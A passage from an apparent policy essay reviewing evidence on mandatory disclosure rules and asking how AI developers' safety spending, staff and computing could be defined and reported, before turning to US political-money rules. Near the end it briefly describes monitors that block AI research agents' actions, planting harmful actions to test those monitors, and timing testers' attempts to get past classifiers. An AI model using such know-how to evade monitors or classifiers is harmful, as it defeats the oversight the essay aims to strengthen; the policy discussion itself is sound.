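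Share prices may partly explain how moving a public record from one place to another could make mines safer. When a company filed an 8-K about an imminent-danger order, its shares fell by an average of 0.41 percent relative to the market over two days. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $41 million, more than a quarter of the $152 million in fines that the agency levied on the whole industry in 2011. Before the law, such orders appeared only on the agency's website and had no detectable effect on share prices over the following five days.

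Mutual funds also sold more of their shares when a danger order appeared in a filing as well as on the website. Funds that advertise socially responsible investing seem to have sold the most, but they owned only about 0.3 percent of the average company, so their sales can't account for much of the fall in price.

The evidence that share prices caused the improvement is much weaker than the evidence that safety improved. The average price drop only just passes a loose test of statistical significance, and about three quarters of the companies never filed a danger-order 8-K. Executives may have had a more personal reason to act, because they certify their company's financial reports each quarter. After 2010 those reports contained the citations, which made it harder for an executive to claim not to have known about a dangerous mine. Christensen and colleagues mention shame and management attention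 as possible causes but could not measure how much either mattered.

The safety improvement also cost money. Output per hour at the reporting companies' coal mines fell by about 7 percent relative to other coal mines. If labour costs are about an eighth of a coal mine's revenue, as the researchers assume, the loss came to about 0.9 percent of revenue. Burton (2016) argues in *How Dodd–Frank Mandated Disclosures Harm, Rather than Protect, Investors* that the mine-safety rule and several others in the same law harm investors. If shareholders bore the lost output and miners gained the safety, he could be right about investors and the rule could still be worth having. Christensen and colleagues do not judge whether it was, because they had no objective way to weigh fewer injuries against lost output.

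They add that their results may not extend to private companies, which have no share price to fall.

### Carbon emissions in Britain and the United States

A British law of 2013 similarly made listed UK companies publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Factories covered by the European Union's carbon market already reported their emissions to a public register, after checks by outside verifiers. But a reader who wanted a company's total had to find out which factories it owned and add up their emissions.

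*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared the total verified emissions of UK companies with those of listed companies elsewhere in the EU from 2009 to 2018. The UK companies' emissions fell by about 8 percent relative to the others. Emissions per euro of sales fell by about 10 percent, so the companies had not simply produced less. The study found no clear effect on profit margins.

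Only 24 of the companies in this comparison were subject to the British law, so a few unusual ones could have strongly influenced the average. The effect also seems to have been temporary. The gap between UK and other companies opened as soon as reporting began and lasted about two years before the groups converged again. Perhaps the companies made the cheap cuts first, or readers lost interest once the figures were no longer new.

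Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, studied the same law and estimated that emissions fell by about 16 percent, twice as much as Downar and colleagues estimated. They used emissions that companies had reported voluntarily and estimates by private data firms, whereas the latter used verified factory data. The smaller estimate is therefore based on better measurements, although it covers only emissions from the companies' European factories.

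Both estimates also leave out many emissions. Downar and colleagues measured direct emissions (Scope 1) from a company's own chimneys and boilers. A company can reduce these by shutting its own generator and buying electricity from the grid, which moves the emissions into Scope 2. Scope 3 covers emissions by suppliers and customers. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites a 2021 estimate that Scope 3 is on average 11.4 times as large as the other two combined. For a company with that ratio, Scopes 1 and 2 make up about 8 percent of its footprint. Cutting them by 8 percent would reduce the footprint by less than 1 percent, and a company that did so by outsourcing polluting work would not reduce it at all.

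In 2010, the US Environmental Protection Agency began requiring more than 6,200 plants, responsible for about half of the country's greenhouse gas emissions, to report their emissions. The agency received the first figures in 2011 but did not publish them until January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) used this delay to separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them.

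After US plants' emissions figures became public, their emissions fell by 7.9 percent relative to those of similar plants in Canada, which had been publishing theirs since 2004. Tomar found no significant fall while the US plants were only measuring their emissions and reporting them privately. This result is less certain, because nobody had collected comparable figures before 2010 and he had to estimate them statistically. It still casts doubt on the management saying that what gets measured gets managed.

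Tomar found no strong evidence that investors, customers or the general public had pressured the plants. Competitors seem to have been the readers who mattered. A plant manager could now see that a rival made the same product with less fuel, and sometimes which boilers or furnaces it used. Plants that looked dirtier than their peers in the published figures made larger cuts, and differences within industries shrank by 20 to 31 percent. Companies that often looked up their rivals' financial filings also cut more than those that didn't.

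Companies that know how to cut emissions still need a reason to do it. Tomar thinks the reason was fear of future legislation, since the cuts were larger at plants in states whose senators favoured action on climate change. The main weakness of his study is that it compares two countries, so anything else that affected American industry differently from Canadian industry after 2012 could have added to the estimate.

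### Fracking and local pressure

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases oil and gas by pumping fluid into deep rock. Much of the fluid comes back up, along with very salty water from deep underground, and some of this mixture can leak or spill into rivers. Between 2010 and 2015, some US states began requiring companies to publish each new well's location and operator and the chemicals in the fluid.

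Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, tested whether river pollution fell after the rules. They combined records of about 154,000 wells in 16 states with 325,000 measurements of four substances typical of fracking wastewater: bromide, chloride, barium and strontium. They compared areas with fracking to nearby areas without it, before and after each state's rule. Concentrations fell by 9 to 14 percent, although the result for bromide was not statistically significant. There was no such fall in areas with only conventional wells, which the rules didn't cover.

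The timing of the pollution supports the same conclusion. Salt levels in nearby water normally jump three to six months after drilling starts, when a new well brings up large amounts of wastewater. After the rules came in, these jumps were 22 percent smaller. Companies also had fewer spills and leaks.

Two features make this study more convincing than most. Government agencies and other monitoring groups measured the water, so the companies couldn't improve the results by changing their reports. The companies also improved their handling of the water that came out of the ground, which they did not have to disclose. Careless handling of that water had caused most of the pollution, but the forms covered only the chemicals the companies pumped in.

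Local pressure is the most likely reason. After a state's rule took effect, newspapers wrote more about fracking, more people volunteered for groups that opposed it, and there were more protests. Water quality improved most in counties that had a local newspaper or an environmental group. Those counties may differ from others in many ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. But it fits the later steps of the chain, in which somebody has to read the information and put pressure on the company. The absolute amount of pollution was small, however, and an earlier study by the same researchers had found that the salts were well below toxic levels.

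### Payments abroad and salaries at home

Oil and mining companies pay foreign governments for the right to extract their resources. Campaigners have long suspected that some companies underpay and that officials steal some of the money. European countries and Canada therefore made their companies publish these payments. In *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures*, Rauter (2020) compared companies that had to publish with competitors that did not. The disclosing companies paid host governments more, but invested less and obtained fewer extraction licences. The changes were larger for companies at high risk of public shaming.

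A host country could gain or lose from disclosure. It collects more from each disclosing company, but some of those companies do less business there, and a competitor that publishes nothing may win the licence. This is a general risk when a rule covers only some companies in a market.

The SEC (2020) adopted an American version over the objection of Commissioner Allison Herren Lee, who argued that companies could combine so many payments into a single figure that the disclosure would be of little use to investors or anti-corruption campaigners. In a statement also published by the SEC (2020), Commissioner Elad Roisman supported the rule because it limited the burden on companies, but he asked Congress to stop using securities disclosure for social policy. His argument is about who should make such rules, so it would apply even to an effective rule.

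Pay is easier to publish and understand than almost anything else. In 2010 the Los Angeles Times revealed that Bell, a small and fairly poor city in California, was paying its city manager almost $800,000 a year. The state then required cities to put salaries online. *Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?* (2017), by the economist Alexandre Mas, compares cities that had already published salaries with those that were doing so for the first time. In the cities publishing for the first time, top managers' pay fell by about 7 percent on average, mostly through actual cuts, and their quit rate rose by 75 percent.

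Mas found that cuts were larger wherever pay was high, whether or not the city's size and circumstances justified it. If voters had used the information to catch overpayment, the cuts should have been deepest where pay was out of line with those factors. The public seems to have disliked large salaries as such, and some cities may have lost managers who were worth the money. The rule clearly had an effect, but it's less clear that it made the cities better run.

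### What forced reporting costs

Accounts are useful to competitors as well as investors. A small manufacturer that has to publish its profit margin may reveal that its new product is worth copying. Matthias Breuer, Christian Leuz and Steven Vanhaverbeke studied this problem in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (2019). In Europe a company's size determines how much it must publish, so they could compare companies with different disclosure requirements. They also used a German reform that began enforcing a disclosure requirement most private companies had been ignoring.

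One study found that forcing companies to publish their accounts discouraged innovation. Other companies learned something from the published accounts, but not enough to make up for the loss across an industry. Innovation also became more concentrated in a few large companies. These results come mainly from private companies with little public profile, and a developer whose finances are already widely reported has fewer such secrets to lose. Detailed figures on research spending or computing could still help its rivals, as the plant managers in Tomar's study helped each other.

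In *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure* (2018), Darren Bernard, David Burgstahler and Devrimi Kaya found signs that European private companies were holding down their reported size to stay below the thresholds at which they would have to publish more or pay for an audit. Some of this is only bookkeeping, but a company harms its business if it turns down orders or new staff to stay under a threshold.

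Other companies avoid disclosure by leaving the market that requires it. In 1999 US regulators told companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, a market for small stocks, to file reports with the SEC or leave the market. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz found in *Economic consequences of SEC disclosure regulation* (2005) that most of the companies that had not been filing moved to a less regulated market. The rule helped companies that were already filing, whose shares became easier to trade. It was meant to give investors more information, but investors in the companies that left ended up with shares in a market that required less. OpenAI's remark that some of its plans would be easier as a private company suggests that large companies make similar calculations.

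Disclosure can also change whom an organisation is willing to serve. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgery patients by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons knew things about their patients that the adjustment missed, so they could improve their rates by choosing healthier patients rather than by giving better care. David Dranove and three other economists found in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that doctors did begin to favour healthier patients for surgery. On balance, publishing the rates raised costs and made outcomes worse, particularly for sicker patients.

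### The dispute over the Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires US factories to report each year how much of certain chemicals they release. Many later disclosure laws copied it. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, and supporters often cite this as proof that publication alone can reduce pollution.

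James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day its first figures came out. Researchers still disagree about whether the inventory reduced pollution. Tomar treats it as an apparent success and notes that earlier scholars credited it with a dramatic fall in emissions. Bonetti and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say changes in pollution are hard to attribute to the rule.

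Skeptics' main objection is that nobody collected comparable figures before the Toxics Release Inventory began, so researchers can't tell whether releases were already falling before the reported decline after 1988. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so some factories would have had to clean up anyway. Linda Bui suggested in 2005 that oil refineries' toxic releases may have fallen partly as a by-product of ordinary limits on other pollutants.

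The other difficulty is that factories mostly estimated their own releases, and the rules often let them choose the method. A factory could therefore report less pollution by changing a formula or reclassifying waste as recycled material. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), by Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large falls in reported emissions did not always match the readings. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, looked particularly unreliable.

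None of this shows that the inventory failed, since some factories did change their processes and release less. But the widely quoted fall of nearly half is in reported pollution, and no one knows how much the rule reduced actual releases to air and water.

### What the more successful rules had in common

Comparing these rules gives some idea of what makes disclosure work.

| Rule | Readers who seem to have mattered | Source of the outcome figures | What followed |
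| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US mine safety | Investors, perhaps the executives themselves | Government inspectors; injuries reported under threat of prison | Injuries down about 13% |
| UK carbon reporting | Not established | Outside verifiers | Direct emissions down about 8%, then convergence |
| US plant emissions | Competitors, with lawmakers in the background | The plants, with automated checks by the EPA | Emissions down 7.9% |
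| Fracking | Neighbours, newspapers, campaigners | Independent water monitoring | Three salts down 9–14% |
| California city salaries | Voters | City pay records | Top pay down about 7%, many more resignations |
| Heart surgery report cards | Patients and their doctors | Hospital records | Worse outcomes for sicker patients |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Investors, neighbours | The factories' own estimates | Reported releases down, true effect disputed |

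This evidence covers only seven rules, and researchers are more likely to study and publish cases where disclosure had an effect. The effects are also modest, since even the favourable studies found that roughly nine tenths of the injuries or emissions remained after disclosure.

The successful rules all concerned a countable outcome, such as injuries, tonnes or milligrams per litre. By contrast, under the 2010 rule on minerals that may have financed armed groups, a manufacturer often has to trace its metal through a long line of traders and smelters, and the number of company reports is a poor measure of whether armed groups have less money. Maciá (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, notes that few studies have tested whether such supply-chain rules put any pressure on companies.

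A published figure is useful only if it measures the right thing. Publishing heart surgery death rates encouraged doctors to avoid difficult patients, even though deaths are easy to count. Spending figures carry the opposite risk, because a company can spend more on a good cause without getting better results.

Readers also need similar companies to compare. The effect Tomar measured depended on managers being able to find a plant much like their own. In the British study, companies with many factories in several countries and industries reduced their emissions less than simpler companies. Managers of the more complex companies may find it harder to make changes everywhere, and a single total for the whole company gives readers little to compare. There are fewer than a dozen leading AI developers, and some are small parts of much larger groups, so good comparisons would be difficult even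 with a common format.

Someone must also be able to put pressure on the company, though it need not be the public. Shareholders can sell, neighbours can protest and lawmakers can threaten a stricter rule. The plants in Tomar's study had little to fear from ordinary readers, but their managers could imagine Congress using the same figures to set a carbon price. A disclosure rule may therefore work better when a stricter law looks likely, and its effect may fade if that prospect disappears.

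The company also has to be able to improve. Katharina Hombach and Thorsten Sellhorn include this among their conditions for a real effect, and Downar and colleagues apply their criteria to the British law. A mine owner can fix a roof or slow down production, but a manager who can't see how to improve a figure, or can't afford to, can only change how the company calculates it.

An outside check makes that harder. Federal inspectors must visit an underground mine at least four times a year, and an employer who hides a serious injury can go to prison. Polluters reporting to the Toxics Release Inventory faced much less scrutiny of their estimates. The American carbon programme falls in between. The EPA tests the figures for errors and can fine a company up to $37,500 a day, but it had never taken enforcement action when Tomar wrote. His result suggests that a rule can still have an effect when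 the check is weak. However, his outcome data came from the plants themselves, so some of the 7.9 percent could be a change in reporting. The fracking study avoids this problem because it used tests of the rivers.

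## What counts as safety spending

The disclosure rules with the best results covered things that people could measure, such as injuries or the salts in a river. Safety spending is harder to measure, even though it is only money, because people can disagree about which purchases were for safety. Two honest accountants could go through the same developer's books, agree on everything it had bought, and still calculate safety shares of spending that differ by a factor of almost six.

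### Five kinds of work

Hardly anyone disputes that alignment and interpretability research are safety work. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, including when it could do otherwise unnoticed. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to find out why it produces a particular answer. In a typical project, one team deliberately trains a model with a hidden flaw and a second team tries to find the flaw.

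Dangerous-capability testing measures whether a model could help someone do things like make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A test protects people only if the company acts on the result. Testing can also serve as product research. For example, a company may learn that its model is good at finding software vulnerabilities, which is a dangerous ability but also one it can sell.

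Safeguards against misuse are a broad category. The Transparency Hub on Anthropic's website lists age checks, investigations of abusive accounts, a banner that directs users to official voting information, and classifiers, which are smaller programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones. Classifiers run whenever customers use the model, so their cost rises with sales even if the company does nothing new to prevent misuse.

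Security protects the model from thieves, who could remove its safeguards, and from the company's own staff. Anthropic, for example, requires two people to approve access to its models. But a model that cost billions to train is also the company's most valuable property, so any owner would protect it for commercial reasons alone.

Training that makes a model both safer and more useful is the hardest category to classify. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The method came partly out of safety research at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The method then helped turn the GPT models into ChatGPT. This work had something to do with safety, but it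 would be strange to count the making of ChatGPT as a safety expense.

### One budget, four percentages

A hypothetical developer that spends $10 billion a year, somewhat more than Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, could add up its safety spending as follows.

| Work included | Added cost | Running total | Share of budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research and dangerous-capability testing | $350 million | $350 million | 3.5% |
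| Plus safeguards against misuse | $250 million | $600 million | 6% |
| Plus security | $500 million | $1.1 billion | 11% |
| Plus dual-purpose training | $900 million | $2 billion | 20% |

The company could publish any of the four percentages without lying. It could also publish 6 percent one year and 11 percent the next, and a reader who missed a footnote would think the company had nearly doubled its effort.

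Defining safety spending by purpose, so that money counts if the company spent it to reduce harm, works well for the first row of the table but fails for the last, where the $900 million has two purposes. Counting all of it gives 20 percent, counting half gives 15.5 percent, and counting none gives 11 percent. The definition suits accountants, who already sort costs by purpose, but purposes are easy to write down after the fact. A manager who needs computing time and knows that the company wants a higher safety figure will find a safety purpose in most projects.

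A stricter definition counts only work that the company would not do without a safety motive. Suppose a developer indifferent to safety would still pay for $50 million of the research, because it helps engineers fix faults, and $150 million of the safeguards, because business customers won't buy a chatbot that insults their clients. It would also pay for $400 million of the security and all of the dual-purpose training. That leaves $300 million of research and testing, $100 million of safeguards and $100 million of security, which together make up 5 percent of the budget.

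This second definition comes closer to measuring how much a company gives up for safety, which is what critics want to know. But nobody can audit it, because the indifferent developer doesn't exist and even the company's own managers can only guess what such a developer would do. It also gives odd results when the law changes. If a legislature made dangerous-capability tests compulsory, even an indifferent developer would run them to avoid the fines, so every company's measured safety spending would fall on the day the law took effect. A disclosure rule therefore has to sort costs by purpose and treat mixed cases in a fixed way. The stricter second definition is more useful to a researcher asking whether a company's conduct has cost it anything.

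Both definitions leave out the income a company loses by delaying a model. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If a model would earn $50 million a day, holding it back for three weeks would cost $1.05 billion, three times the imaginary company's budget for research and testing. The accounts would not show this as an expense. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, so investors may not learn much about such choices from it either.

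### Dollars, staff and computing power

Safety's share of a company's resources can depend even more on the unit of measurement than on the definition of safety. A company might have two teams of 50 people, with each person costing $1 million a year. One team studies interpretability and uses $10 million of computing, while the other trains the next large model and uses $2 billion. Safety then accounts for half of the staff, just under 3 percent of the spending and 0.5 percent of the computing power.

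Dollars are a useful measure because companies already keep audited records of them. But US accounts combine all research costs into one total, and dollar figures also change with prices. If chips become cheaper, a team can run the same experiments for less money, and its work will appear to have been cut back.

Staff numbers are easy to understand and suit work that depends on judgement. They also tend to become public without the company disclosing them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of staff working there on the long-term risks of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. However, staff numbers depend on job titles, and many engineers spend only part of their week on safety.

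Computing power is the easiest of the three to measure closely because computers can log their use automatically. Researchers also compete for it, so how a company allocates it reveals something about the company's priorities. But measuring it undercounts safety work that needs more thought than hardware. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic made this point when it published its own computing figures.

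The share spent on safety also depends on the total it is measured against. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI development, describes an example developer that uses 64 percent of its computing power for research that makes models more capable, 4 percent for other research, and 4 percent to run safeguard classifiers. The rest serves customers or stands idle. If all the other research is safety research, it makes up 4 percent of all computing and about 6 percent of research computing. Counting the classifiers as well raises the safety share of all computing to 8 percent.

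### OpenAI's 20 percent

The best-known promise about safety resources shows how much trouble a missing definition can cause. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this effort.

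The last three words matter a lot when a company is growing quickly. Suppose it had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and had 1,000 units two years later. The promise covers 20 units, which is 20 percent of the old capacity and 2 percent of the new. If the company can spread them evenly over four years, the team gets 5 a year, or 0.5 percent of the later capacity.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Fortune's sources also said that OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the share. The evidence that the team sometimes lacked compute is fairly strong, since Leike said so under his own name,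 but no outsider has seen the records.

That summer a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. The company replied that it had always meant the 20 percent to cover safety efforts across the company, not one team. The 2023 announcement is hard to read that way, because it described the computing power and the new team as parts of a plan to solve a single research problem. The change also made the promise much easier to keep. If the imaginary developer above divided its computing power in the same proportions as its money, it could count its security and dual-purpose training and say it had already reached 20 percent.

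### The call for a third

In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal Science. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that safety research was lagging far behind, and cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

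If the imaginary developer's whole budget counts as research, a third of it is about $3.33 billion. To reach that amount, the developer would have to spend another $2.98 billion on safety under the narrowest definition in the table, or $1.33 billion under the widest. Switching from the narrowest definition to the widest would therefore shrink the gap by $1.65 billion without any new spending.

Supporters of a target can argue that a clear number is easy to campaign for, and that a company far below it under any definition should explain why. But a safety team can't always use ten times as much money well at short notice. Experienced researchers are scarce, and the extra money might go to weak projects or to ordinary engineering relabeled as safety work. A third seems reasonable as a statement of how seriously companies should take the problem, but a legal threshold would need a definition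 of safety spending, which the article didn't supply.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic has since published a more careful figure. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they divide their computing power, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee their AI agents. During the week of 13 to 20 July, Anthropic used 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development on safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Safety here meant work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation. In the part of the research that AI agents carried out, the safety share was 12 percent.

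Anthropic's figure improves on OpenAI's promise because it describes something that has already happened, names the period it covers and gives examples of what it includes. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports that Anthropic classified work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. That choice lowers the safety share, so the company doesn't seem to have decided the hardest cases to make itself look good.

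One week is a small sample, though, and Anthropic chose it. A large training run that week would have lowered the share, and a round of tests before a release would have raised it. Anthropic has said it will publish such measures regularly, which should show how typical the week was. It also plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor the measures.

The press has already changed the number's meaning. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary writes for Bloomberg that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Anthropic's 6 percent covered only research computing, and monitoring usually means watching a system in use. Since a specialist reporter lost these distinctions within a day, a law shouldn't rely on ordinary readers to make them.

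Tom's Hardware gives a figure of at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that is about $360 million. This rough estimate could be far off, because the sample week fell after the half-year ended and some of the $5.93 billion may not have gone to research. It also leaves out salaries, which may be the larger cost for some safety teams.

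Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no amount for safety research, according to The Indian Express article *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which drew on a Reuters review of the document. The draft warned that the returns on safety investment were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people. The public version, from October, doesn't seem to give an amount either. The Los Angeles Times column on it, for example, discusses computing costs at length but mentions no safety budget.

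The company's filing duties as a public benefit corporation don't appear to have produced a figure either. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses progress under five headings, the first being solving the technical problems of AI safety, but its table of contents has no section on spending. The Transparency Hub gives amounts for several other programmes with clearly bounded spending, including $200 million for a partnership with the Gates Foundation and $150 million for a fellowship scheme. It describes the company's safety work in much more detail but gives no amount for any of it.

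Other sources don't fill the gap. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment, announced in October 2025, covered both curing diseases and making society resilient to AI, with no division between the two. That money is also philanthropy, separate from what the company spends on its own models. The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, grades developers from A to F on matters such as published safety research and support for outside researchers. A company could raise its grade by publishing research it used to keep private, without spending more on it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, estimates that about 600 people worldwide work full-time on technical AI safety, but the count includes universities and non-profits and depends on which organisations he thought to list.

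### Europe's test of adequacy

The European Union does not have to define safety spending because it does not ask developers how much they spend. Developers can voluntarily follow its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

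That chapter has a measure on the "allocation of appropriate resources". A developer first decides who is responsible for managing its models' systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Its management must then check whether those people have enough resources for the risks involved. The code lists four kinds of resources: staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge.

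Requiring that the people responsible for safety have the resources and information they need has some advantages over requiring a percentage of spending. A company can't meet the requirement by moving costs from one heading to another, because that doesn't change whether those people have what they need. A small developer with a fairly harmless model can meet it while spending little. Including information is also sensible, since even a well-paid safety team can't work on the next model if nobody tells it about that model.

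The measure sets no figure for "appropriate" resources, and signatories don't have to publish what they allocate. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can demand documents and judge for itself, but employees, customers and researchers have to trust its judgement. A public breakdown of spending could complement the measure by giving outsiders some evidence about whether the resources were adequate.

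### How charities count

US charities already have to sort their spending in roughly this way. Most divide their costs into programmes, management and fundraising on their annual tax return. Donors prefer charities that spend little on fundraising, so managers have a reason to report a low figure for it.

Many charities report spending nothing on fundraising, including some that receive large donations from the public. In *Expense Misreporting in Nonprofit Organizations* (2006), Ranjani Krishnan, Michelle Yetman and Robert Yetman compared tax returns with other financial records and concluded that improper reporting explained at least some of these zeros. Charities that used an outside accountant were less likely to misreport.

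AI developers would face the same temptation in the other direction, since they would want their safety spending to look large. No law sets a minimum for what charities spend on programmes, so those that misreported apparently did so just to please readers.

Like dual-purpose training, a charity's leaflet can serve two purposes, such as explaining the signs of a stroke and asking for money. Accounting rules let the charity count part of the cost as programme spending only if the leaflet passes three tests, of purpose, audience and content. If the charity sends it only to likely donors, for example, the leaflet will probably fail the audience test. The entire cost then normally counts as fundraising, even the part that paid for the medical advice.

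Developers could apply the same idea to training. A project would count partly as safety work only if the company had written down a specific risk before the project began, measured that risk before and after, and would have considered the project a failure if the risk had stayed the same. Otherwise the whole cost would count as capability work. This rule would misclassify some real safety spending, but the error would always lower the safety figure, which the company has an interest in making large.

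### What happened when insurers had to hit a percentage

Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has gone further than disclosure by requiring American health insurers to spend a minimum share of their premiums on medical care and on improving its quality. The minimum is 80 percent for policies sold to individuals and small employers and 85 percent for large groups. Insurers that fall short must refund the difference to their customers.

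An insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $70 in medical claims can bring claims to 80 percent of premiums by cutting the premium to $87.50, as lawmakers hoped. It can also keep the premium at $100 and let claims rise to $80, perhaps by bargaining less hard with hospitals.

In *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (2019), Steve Cicala, Ethan Lieber and Victoria Marone compared insurers that had been below the minimum with those that already met it. Claims rose almost one for one with an insurer's shortfall, by about 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the group market. Premiums didn't change, so the insurers reached the required share mostly by spending more on claims.

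Some of the extra claims may have paid for useful care. A spending ratio can't show whether they did, because an unnecessary scan raises it as much as a necessary one. A minimum safety share would create a similar problem for AI developers. If a safety team halved the cost of its tests, the company's safety share would fall, possibly below the legal minimum. Its managers would therefore have a reason to prefer the more expensive tests, even if they worked no better.

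Insurers also had a fairly clear category to report, since a hospital bill is easy to recognise. The disputes arose over quality improvement, a vaguer category that also counts toward the minimum. In 2022 the government had to specify that only costs directly related to improving quality counted, after finding that some insurers had included overheads. Most safety spending is more like quality improvement than like a hospital bill. The two precedents suggest that publishing a breakdown is worth trying, but that a required percentage should wait, perhaps for a long time.

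### What a workable rule would need

The first requirement is a fixed set of categories, with separate figures for each. If every developer published figures for the four rows of the table, nobody would have to settle what "safety spending" means. Readers who consider security an ordinary business expense, for example, could leave it out. Each row would need figures for dollars, staff and computing power, because any one of these measures alone is misleading.

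Any definition would still have to hold up when companies reframe their projects to get around it. Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for such a definition of capability work in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect measure and would rather count harmless work as capability work than the reverse. Applied to safety spending, this preference would make the reported figure a minimum, as the rule for charity leaflets does.

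They also treat work that uses little computing power as negligible, which makes sense for their aim of slowing AI down. That approach wouldn't work in a rule on safety spending, because a good deal of safety research uses little computing power and would be left out of the figures.

Companies would also have to state how they allocate shared costs and use the same method every year. Dean and Larsen explain how this could work for computing power. A developer would log every job its chips run, convert different chips into a common unit and classify each job. About every two weeks, it would publish the totals, the method and an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, picked at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. The sample is useful because a company that had filed ordinary product training under safety would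 risk having to describe it in public.

An outside auditor would then check the logs and the classification. Dean and Larsen want the figures to start in the safety documents that California law requires and to move as soon as possible into financial disclosures, where a false statement carries real liability. They expect that liability to make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully. These checks could still miss computers that a company rents elsewhere and leaves out of the log, or work that employees mislabel without telling their managers.

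Dean and Larsen think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough for their plan, which cuts capability research from about 66 percent of computing to 20 percent, but it may not be accurate enough to measure safety work. If they mean 6 percent of all computing power, the possible error exceeds the 4 percent that their example developer uses for all research outside the capability category. An auditor of safety spending would have to check that small category more closely than the rest.

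Finally, the rule should require developers to report outcomes as well as inputs. Anthropic's September figures include some possible measures. Its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions that its research and engineering agents made in August, and staff reviewed about 50 high-priority cases a week. These numbers are hard to interpret on their own, because a low rate of blocked actions can mean well-behaved agents or a poor monitor. A regulator could have outsiders plant harmful actions and publish the share that the monitor caught. It could also test classifiers by recording how long independent testers took to get past them. Developers would train for those tests, much as surgeons chose patients who improved their death rates, so the testers would have to keep changing the tests.

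## What the law requires on political money

Congress has defined political spending in great detail, though it has never defined AI safety spending. These definitions matter because a company can pay for much the same television advertisement in several ways. Depending on which it chooses, voters may learn the company's name within days, only after the election, or never.

### Four kinds of political money

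A contribution is money, goods or services that a donor gives to a candidate, party or political committee. Independent spending is money spent, without the candidate's involvement, on messages that openly urge people to vote for or against a candidate. Issue advertising discusses a policy or politician without asking for a vote, as in "Tell Senator Smith to drop the AI bill" rather than "Vote against Senator Smith." Lobbying is direct contact with officials to influence laws or government decisions.

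The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the rules on the first three. Most of the limits and deadlines in this table come from its pages *Contribution limits*, *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 5* and *Making electioneering communications*. The table covers federal elections and lists gifts to super PACs separately because the ordinary limits don't apply to them.

| Type of money | Who reports what | When | Limit on a company | Limit on each executive or investor |
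| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution to a candidate | The campaign names people who give more than $200 | Usually quarterly; within 48 hours for gifts of $1,000 or more just before an election | Complete ban | $3,500 per election |
| Gift to a super PAC | The super PAC names those who give more than $200 | Monthly or quarterly in an election year | None, but federal contractors may not give | None |
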